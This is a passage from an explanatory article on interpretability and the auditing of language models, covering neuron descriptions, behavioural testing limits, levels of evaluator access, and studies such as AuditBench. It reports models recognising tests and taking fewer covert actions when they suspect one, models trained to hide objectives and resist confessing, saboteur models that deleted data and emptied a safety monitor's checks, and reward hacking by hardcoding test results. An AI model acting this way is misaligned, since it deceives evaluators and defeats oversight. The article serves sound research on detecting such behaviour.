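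| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

If each of these neurons had a perfect one-line description, a person reading one line per second would need about four hours to read the descriptions for a single token in the smallest Gemma and 79 hours in the largest. Agents can read faster, but they would still have to work out which of the largest model's 286,000 lines mattered for their question.

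The group also found that Goodfire's 7.8% figure excludes a shared expert, which processes every token and which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens.

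Part of the growth may come from how the group set the limit. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit is stricter for them in absolute terms. The loss may rise by 0.087 in a model that starts at 3, but by only 0.058 in one that starts at 2. This difference seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase, but it could matter for Granite.

The post's title also claims more than the measurements show, since they cover how many neurons a model needs, not whether anyone can read them. In late November the group was still planning the study to test Cammarata's 90%. He expects size to help in one respect, because larger models have more specific neurons, which are easier to recognise. For example, a neuron for one model of car is easier to label than a neuron for vehicles. Both could be right, in which case each part becomes easier to read as the number of parts grows.

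### Same neurons, different functions

A complete set of accurate descriptions would still not explain the network. The two hidden neurons of the XOR network have about the clearest descriptions possible. The first, h1, counts the inputs that are on, and h2 signals that both are. What the network computes depends on how the output combines them:

| Inputs on | h1 | h2 | h1 − 2·h2 | h1 − h2 | h2 alone |
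|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first combination detects exactly one input, the second at least one, and the third both. Someone who knew only the neuron descriptions could not tell which of the three networks they had. With two neurons, they could find out by looking at the output weights. But in a large model, neurons in later layers recombine the outputs of thousands of earlier ones, and attention layers, which neuron descriptions do not cover, move the results between tokens.

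The contribution of a neuron with several meanings also depends on which other neurons fire with it. When the Colorado neuron fires, later layers need other signals to distinguish text about the state from text about a storm.

Nanda's main worry is about guarantees. In a deliberately absurd example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would give any warning. This worry is one reason people who accept many of Cammarata's findings may still agree with Nanda that the findings don't significantly change the big picture.

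According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models. This does not directly contradict Cammarata's 90%, which is the share of poles for which a person or an AI tool can name a main job. Hilton's figure concerns how the whole model works, which a person could fail to understand even if they knew the main job of every pole.

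Cammarata has acknowledged, according to *Media Monitor*, that some people took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In passages that thezvi quotes from the essay, he hopes that understanding will build on itself, as in a crossword, where each answer narrows the ones that cross it. He suggests that understanding the whole network might be easier than isolating one worrying part of it, such as deception, because the surrounding neurons would constrain the explanation. He calls the boldest version of this idea, that reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

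The weights of a trained network give some indication of which neurons interact, but nearly every neuron interacts with thousands of others. The largest Gemma needs 286,000 neurons for one token. These form about 41 billion pairs, and a dangerous combination could involve more than two neurons.

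## What can inputs and outputs alone reveal about a network's workings?

Nobody can check 41 billion pairs of neurons by hand, so one alternative is to study only a network's inputs and outputs. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare this approach to behaviourism, which dominated academic psychology in the 1950s and explained behaviour by stimulus and response alone. Behaviourism lost ground in the 1960s because it could not account for abilities such as learning a language. They think most research on deep learning still rests on the behaviourist assumption.

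Three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr help show what studying only inputs and outputs leaves out. The highest level is the goal, meaning which output should go with which input. The middle level is the algorithm and the representations it works on, and the lowest is the implementation in brain cells or software. Tests of outputs provide direct evidence only about the goal.

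### Two networks that pass the same tests

The two small XOR networks share a goal but use different algorithms. The counting network computes ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and the comparing network computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). They agree on all four on/off inputs, but both formulas also accept other numbers:

| x1 | x2 | Counting network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
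| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The networks give the same output whenever one input is exactly 0 or 1 and the other is anywhere from 0 to 1. A tester who held one input at 0 or 1 and tried a thousand values in that range for the other would find no difference between the networks. But their outputs always differ when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1.

If inputs can take values other than 0 and 1, knowing that a network passes the four on/off tests isn't enough to predict its outputs for those values, let alone to identify the mechanism that produces them.

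Outputs can still rule out a mechanism. A network that outputs 0 at (0.5, 0.5) is not the counting network. If the tester already knew the network was one of these two, that single test would identify it.

### More prompts than anyone can test

A language model's inputs are made of whole tokens, so there are no halfway inputs, but there are still too many prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 10^47, prompts of ten tokens. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10^30 years. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish makes exhaustive testing practical only for short prompts. If only 20 tokens could sensibly come next at each position, there would be about ten trillion prompts of ten tokens and about 10^130 of a hundred tokens.

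Random sampling can still put an upper bound on a model's failure rate, however many prompts are possible. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts its users send, and a tester draws n of those prompts at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. With 10,000 prompts and a failure rate of 0.03%, that chance is about 5%. So if the model passes all 10,000 tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.03%. In general, the bound after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n.

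But the result is only an average. A service that answers a billion prompts a day could meet this standard and still fail nearly 300,000 times a day. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion prompts would take about 3 billion tests without a failure. An average also doesn't show which prompts cause the failures, and they might all concern the same medicine. The estimate no longer holds if the prompts change, for instance because somebody starts looking for ones that make the model fail. It also doesn't hold if the model responds differently when it detects a test.

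### Moore's sealed machines

In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, the mathematician Edward Moore worked out what an experimenter can learn about a machine without opening it. His machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the experimenter enters a symbol and the machine moves to a new state, which depends on the symbol and the previous state. The experimenter sees an output that depends on the state.

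Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine if nothing else is known about it. There is always another machine that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. After an experiment of 100 steps, for example, the alternative could be a machine that counts its steps, behaves like the first machine for 100 of them, and then behaves differently.

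The experimenter can learn more if they know a limit on the number of states, and the machine can get from any state to any other. Moore showed that a long enough experiment then determines how the machine's distinguishable states lead to one another. The experiment doesn't reveal the wiring, or whether any states behave identically.

"Long enough" can be very long, as Moore illustrated with a combination lock. A lock might move forward one state for each correct symbol, return to the start after a wrong one, and open after ten correct symbols in a row. With 50,000 symbols to choose from, this lock needs only 11 states, but finding the combination could take about 10^47 steps.

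A computer running a neural network also has a finite number of states, so the more encouraging theorem applies to it in principle. In practice, a model that misbehaved only after one particular ten-token phrase would be like the lock, because random testing would almost certainly miss the phrase.

Moore also found a machine in which any two states behave differently, but no single experiment can determine the starting state because every input disturbs the state. Testers with a copy of a model can avoid this problem by restarting the model.

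### Recovering the weights from the outputs

Moore's limit on the number of states is an assumption about the inside of the machine. Under a stronger assumption, that the machine is a network of ReLU neurons, outputs can reveal almost everything inside it. Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, for many such networks, an investigator can work out the number of layers, the number of neurons in each and nearly all the weights by choosing inputs and observing the outputs.

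The method works because the output of a ReLU network changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches on or off, which creates a crease in the graph. In the counting network, let s = x1 + x2. The output stays at 0 while s is negative, rises with a slope of 1 until s reaches 1, and then falls with a slope of −1. The creases show that the network has two neurons, one switching on at s = 0 and the other at s = 1. The slope changes by +1 at the first crease and by −2 at the second, and these changes are the network's two output weights.

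In a deeper network, first-layer neurons make straight creases. The crease of a later neuron bends where it crosses the crease of an earlier one, and the size of the bend gives the weight between the two. Rolnick and Körding's program searches for creases along lines through input space and works out the weights layer by layer.

Even a perfect method can't determine the order of the neurons in a layer or the scale of each neuron's weights. Reordering the neurons, along with their weights, doesn't change any output, so a layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Rescaling a neuron can also leave every output unchanged, as in the earlier example where the weights into h2 grew tenfold and its output weight shrank tenfold. These symmetries are harmless because the neurons still serve the same functions.

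The theorem excludes some networks, including the comparing network. Both of its neurons switch at x1 = x2, so a method that counts creases would find only one neuron. In other excluded networks, an earlier neuron is never on when a later one is, so a small change to the weight between them does not affect the output, and no test can recover the weight's exact value.

In experiments, Rolnick and Körding accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. Some of these networks had learned to recognise handwritten digits. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and the method requires seeing exact outputs and changing inputs by very small amounts, neither of which a chatbot user can normally do.

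The investigator also has to know what type of network they are testing. *Same behavior, different mechanism* proves that for any recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back into each other) and any chosen number of steps, there is a network without feedback that gives the same outputs after that many steps. No number of tests at that step can distinguish the two networks.

Someone who recovered every weight of a large model would still have no explanation of them, just like anyone who downloads Kimi K3.

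### Clocks and pizzas

Trained networks do produce the same behaviour in different ways. A well-known example is modular addition, where numbers wrap round as on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to do this with numbers that wrap round at 59. There are only 3,481 pairs to add, so a tester could try them all.

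Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds their angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. Some language models appear to use this rotation for addition.

The "pizza" algorithm takes the point midway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the midpoint. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer.

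| Sum on a 12-hour dial | Angle of midpoint | Distance from centre (pizza score) | Clock score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 1 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 15° | 0.26 | 1 |
| 4 + 9 = 1 | 195° | 0.26 | 1 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | none | 0 | 1 |

The scores measure how strongly one circle supports the correct answer. The pizza algorithm fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. Networks make up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. A pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it with three.

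The clock algorithm needs multiplication, which attention layers can supply. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, as they do in the comparing network. Networks tended to learn the clock algorithm when they had ordinary attention and the pizza algorithm when their attention was fixed and uniform. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once.

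A tester could not tell the two algorithms apart from their final answers, but could from the scores behind those answers. In a typical pizza network, the score for the correct answer depended heavily on how far apart the two numbers were. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean strong dependence, and got 0.17 for a pizza network and 0.85 for a clock network. So a tester who sees detailed outputs and knows which mechanisms to consider can learn more than one who only marks answers right or wrong.

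McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two algorithms are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each group of neurons in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that fits all the groups.

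McCracken and colleagues accept that clock and pizza circuits can differ in their details. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further and concludes that the two designs use the same algorithm and equivalent representations. Whether two networks share a mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Explaining why certain sums get low scores requires the more detailed description.

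### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from sets of variations. Each picture was drawn by a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. The second network had the same layout but started with random weights, and the researchers trained it by gradient descent to copy the skull. The two pictures look identical, and because a picture shows the output for every pixel, this comparison covers every input.

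The response of each neuron also forms a picture, so a person can see how the network builds the skull. In the bred network, the left-right symmetry appears early, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The neurons of the trained copy form a disorganised patchwork, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing certain individual weights in the bred network made the mouth taller or the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the copy just distorted the picture.

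Kumar and colleagues call the copy's internals a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be one concept, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The difference does not affect the current picture, but it would matter to anyone modifying the network or training it further.

They suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence is thin. Their detailed comparisons cover three pictures, all produced by tiny networks. They also cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three. The objects therefore affected the sum, but GPT-3 didn't necessarily have separate mechanisms for stationery and poultry. A single adding mechanism would make the same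 mistake if it received a wrong number from the animal words.

### Several explanations of one network

Even white-box access may not settle which mechanism a network uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible part of it separately and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. When they interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

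They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network, including matches for both.

The neuron h1 in the counting network shows how one neuron can have several interpretations. Its activation is 0, 1 or 2, so treating it as either on or off requires a cutoff. A cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and one between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Only the first works in this network, because h2 is already an AND gate and two AND gates could not distinguish one input being on from neither being on. In larger networks, more of these choices work. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations across all the circuits they examined rose from 38 to 910,000.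 No network had just one interpretation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one.

A network can have several correct circuits that use different algorithms. Suppose a network contains both the counting and the comparing network, averages their outputs, and answers "yes" if the average is above 0.25. Either half gives the right answer if the other is set to zero, so each is a correct circuit. The full explanation is that the network counts and compares, so a researcher who found one half and called it *the* mechanism would be wrong.

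Language models are too large to search exhaustively, but the circuits found in them also vary. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens that ranged from rare to common. The circuits had different connections, even when the researchers repeated the search with equally common tokens. But the connections found with rare tokens generally also helped with common ones, and in the four larger models, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to come from the search rather than from separate mechanisms.

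A model may use several mechanisms for what people regard as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for variants of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. The number of alternative circuits may also depend on the question. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

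Narrower claims are easier to establish, such as the claim that three attention heads are enough to carry an answer. A researcher can test this by replacing the heads' activations with those from another prompt and checking whether the answer changes to match that prompt's. *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports that experiments with a fixed limit on the chance of error confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models. Showing that three heads are enough doesn't rule out that another set would be too.

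### When behaviour is enough

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling a model. Some purposes require no explanation. A company choosing between two translation models can ask people to grade each model's translations of a random sample of its documents. If its future documents are similar, the company doesn't need to know how the models translate. Similarly, a single dangerous answer shows that a model can give dangerous answers, whatever mechanism produced it.

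Behaviour alone is not enough to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. That also takes some reason to think that the tested cases are a good guide to the others, which knowledge of the mechanism can supply. Knowing the mechanism can also suggest which inputs to test. For example, a tester who knows that an XOR network works by adding up its inputs has a reason to try (0.5, 0.5), because two half-on inputs have the same total as one that is fully on. Davies and Khakzar therefore regard the study of behaviour and the study of internals as complementary.

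## How much does access to the inside add to an evaluation?

When outside evaluators test a commercial model before its release, the developer decides what they may see, so they seldom get to choose between studying its behaviour and studying its internals. Researchers have begun to measure how much access to the internals matters by hiding behaviours in models and checking which tools help investigators find them.

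### Four kinds of access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add two categories to black-box and white-box access:

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | outputs for chosen inputs | standard tests, and searches for prompts that cause failures |
| Grey-box | some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | searches guided by that information |
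| White-box | weights, activations and gradients, and freedom to retrain the model | searches guided by gradients, changes to activations, mechanistic interpretability, retraining |
| Outside-the-box | training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | checks on the data and the development process, and better-aimed tests |

An evaluator can use gradients to find failures in much the same way as they are used in training to reduce errors. A program calculates which small changes to the input numbers would bring the model closer to failing, then makes those changes. This works best for images because pixels, unlike tokens, can be changed slightly. Access to gradients is also less of an advantage for testing a closed language model, because attacks developed on an open model can work on it too. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this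 way.

White-box access also lets evaluators change activations directly, without finding a prompt that would produce them. This could expose a behaviour that only one particular phrase unlocks, as in Moore's combination lock example. But the changed activations may be ones that no prompt can produce, and then the failure would never happen in use. Evaluators can also retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a model's safety training, which shows what the model can still do when it doesn't refuse.

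Developers worry that deeper access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that evaluators could work on site, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities, or run their analyses remotely on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. They admit that nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access both flexible and secure.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because such access provides concrete evidence about the system itself and works regardless of the system's internal design. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, which isn't true of a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

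### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models with 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the likely motive was to complete a practical task or to measure the model's performance. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another.

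The results are AUROC scores. An AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets more "test" answers than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model in each of the three companies' series scored highest, so models released since then are probably even better at recognizing tests.

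A score of 0.89 does not mean a model correctly identifies 89% of tests. Models also mistake real use for tests. In a separate experiment, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers were "test". Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper limit on what models notice without being asked. This assumes the models answer honestly, which the study did not check.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats 10% of tests and 50% of real conversations as real, it will misbehave in 0.1% of tests and 0.5% of real conversations. An evaluator who ran 10,000 tests would see about ten failures and underestimate the real rate by a factor of five. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Tests can also overestimate the real rate if the model behaves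 worse in a simulation because its actions there have no consequences.

Another way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Li and colleagues note that this rate rose from 20% to 80% during training in Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator once declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time.

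*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* therefore also examined activations. In all six models it covered, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a layer's activations) separated test prompts from prompts in real use with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This doesn't establish that the models use the distinction, because the two kinds of prompt presumably differ in wording, and even the random Pythia networks preserved differences in wording.

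### The case for deeper access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) argues that outside evaluators can no longer rely on black-box tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo tests leading models before release, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

Its clearest evidence comes from o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited this reasoning and measured how often o3 took covert actions. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Each change is meaningful only against its own baseline, but in both comparisons o3 took fewer covert actions when its reasoning mentioned a test.

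Ordinary users cannot edit a model's reasoning, but evaluators could do so without seeing its weights or activations. The o3 experiment therefore supports giving evaluators more access than they usually get, though not necessarily full white-box access.

Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found unspoken awareness of being evaluated in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness, in this model and in Claude Opus 4.6, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

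One of Anthropic's tools for finding unspoken awareness is the natural language autoencoder. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build one from two copies of a model. One copy learns to turn a list of activations into a passage of text, and the other learns to turn the text back into activations. Training rewards them for recovering the original list but doesn't explicitly reward them for writing text that is true, so the researchers checked their main examples with other methods.

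Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's unedited reasoning, its activations and versions with fewer safeguards, as well as permission to retrain it. It also wants them to be able to suppress evaluation awareness by the same means as the developer's staff. Apollo says evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness always distorts black-box results. This is a sensible precaution, but the measurements don't show that such distortion always occurs. Apollo also says that activations are harder to disguise through training than outputs, but it cites no experiment comparing the two.

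### Hiding a behaviour and looking for it

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams with different levels of access to identify the objective. It involved reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. With so few teams, it is hard to separate the effect of access from differences in skill or luck, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the test.

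Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game as often as the researchers like, and the single model with 56. Each of the 56 is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The team trained the models to have these behaviours using either example conversations or 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other.

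The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model it was investigating and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each tool had 16 runs on each model, for a total of 896 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | black-box | 58.0% |
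| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | black-box | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue a reply begun for it, with a helper | black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | black-box | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many varied prompts and returned all the results. These tools don't use activations, but they require control over the format of the conversation, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

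The agent also tried four other white-box tools, including a sparse autoencoder and an "activation oracle", a language model that describes activations in words. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Plain-text continuation with a helper reached 86.6% on the same models. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the same weaker training, the tools made almost no difference. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

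The white-box tools also became less useful, even though the training against confession rewarded and penalised only what the models wrote. This counts against the claim that activations are hard to disguise.

The black-box tools had an advantage they might not have elsewhere, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce similar text when it continues plain text. On models that had learned from conversations, the gains were modest, and the stronger training against confession largely removed them, after which no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

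### Why the white-box tools did worse

Three of the white-box tools, including the sparse autoencoder, read activations from a fixed set of 50 general prompts, which are unlikely to reveal a behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic. Another tool had the model write the user's messages, and it produced users who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated researchers from different companies. With this tool and a helper, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the white-box tools helped.

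In another case, the sparse autoencoder gave the agent a useful clue. Some models were biased against AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. On one of these models, the agent found the bias in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat. The autoencoder revealed features about regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and the agent then found the bias in eight runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that had a helper.

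Clues from inside a model can also be hard to interpret. Some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into their code. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems in these models, so the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for cheating. Steering models towards honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

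Even getting the white-box tools to this standard took a lot of work. Their raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use, so Sheshadri and colleagues had to develop several stages of filtering. But some black-box tools failed for similar reasons. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text without a helper, the agent never did. It also mistook a model's increasing enthusiasm during conversations for flattery, even though the summaries it received described the enthusiasm plainly.

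AuditBench compares particular tools used by a particular agent, and a more capable agent might make better use of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than agents without them at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

### Finding saboteurs by their behaviour

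In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well a researcher at Anthropic could identify sabotaging models from their behaviour alone. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The researcher had two hours to distinguish these from two harmless versions, using about 2,100 conversations that an automated auditor had held with the models.

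The researcher classified all five correctly. One saboteur had "fixed" a crashing safety monitor by making its checks return nothing. Another had written in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. In its overall report, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage. Averaging over thousands of conversations, many with minor misbehaviour, obscured the rare clear evidence. A person found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

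The auditor didn't need access to activations, but its task was easier than it might be with a dangerous model, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide. In one conversation, a saboteur considered whether the situation was a test and decided to behave well, but still wrote its hidden goal in its reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a model that recognised the audit might pass it and sabotage real work later.

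### What neurons add

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked for behaviours that further training had added to open models. They compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to work out from the weights what the training had changed. Their examples included backdoors, where a particular trigger sets off bad behaviour. This method requires both models, so an outside auditor would need the developer to provide them.

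As general detectors of harmful text, neurons usually did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

They proved more useful for understanding "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models trained this way. On a multiple-choice test of 1,987 questions about cyberattacks, the models' accuracy had fallen towards chance, so they appeared to have forgotten the material. But when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct one first for most of the questions the original model had got right.

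Grey-box access was enough to discover this. Examining neurons then revealed how unlearning had hidden the answers in some of the models. Certain neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on text about cybersecurity after unlearning, which added noise and disrupted the calculation of the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The study did not test whether these models could help anyone carry out an attack.

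### Detecting, predicting and explaining

Access can help evaluators to detect a behaviour, to predict when it will occur or to explain it, and the evidence differs for each.

Black-box methods have the best record so far for detection, provided that the behaviour appears in the tests. They are weaker when a model conceals an ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in another auditing game from 2025, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Deeper access may be most valuable in such cases, though the unlearning results suggest that evaluators may sometimes need only the model's probabilities.

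None of these studies directly compared how well different kinds of access help people predict behaviour in new conditions. AuditBench counts a correct description of a model's behaviour as a success, but that may not be enough to predict what the model will do in new conditions. Someone who knows that a model praises Anthropic's researchers can predict that it will praise other Anthropic researchers, but not whether it would praise the company's lawyers. The experiments that edited o3's reasoning and suppressed signals in Claude are more relevant, because they estimate how a model would behave if it did not suspect a test. This supports access that allows intervention, although nobody has checked such estimates against a large sample of real use.

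Casper and colleagues suggest how activations might support a broader prediction, such as that a model won't tailor its answers to users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than any number of sample answers. However, a classifier may fail because it is too simple to find the information. Capable language models also usually keep track of what the user has said, so evaluators will seldom get this evidence.

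Evaluators need white-box access to explain how a model produces a behaviour, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. They also need to intervene, as Shone and Dunlap did when they restored the altered neurons. Explaining how the model acquired the behaviour may require outside-the-box access instead. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it. An auditor who could search the training data might have found these documents quickly without any interpretability tool, but the investigator agent could not search it.

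## Does dividing a network into experts make it easier to explain?

Someone with full access to a model still has to choose which parts of it to explain. A mixture-of-experts model seems to come with suitable parts, because its designers have already divided many of its layers into experts, and software can record which experts ran on each token. If each expert had one job, a list of the experts that ran would be a good start on an explanation.

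### How a router chooses experts

Take a layer with N experts, E₁ to E_N. For a token represented by a list of numbers x, the layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies x by a trained matrix, which gives one score for each expert.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.
3. The layer keeps the few experts with the highest weights and sets the other weights to zero, so the other experts never run.
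4. It multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds up the results.

The output is therefore y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x), where gᵢ is the weight of expert i.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and runs the two with the highest scores. Softmax gives the four experts weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the output is 0.64·E₁(x) + 0.24·E₂(x). Some models rescale the chosen weights to add up to 1, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27.

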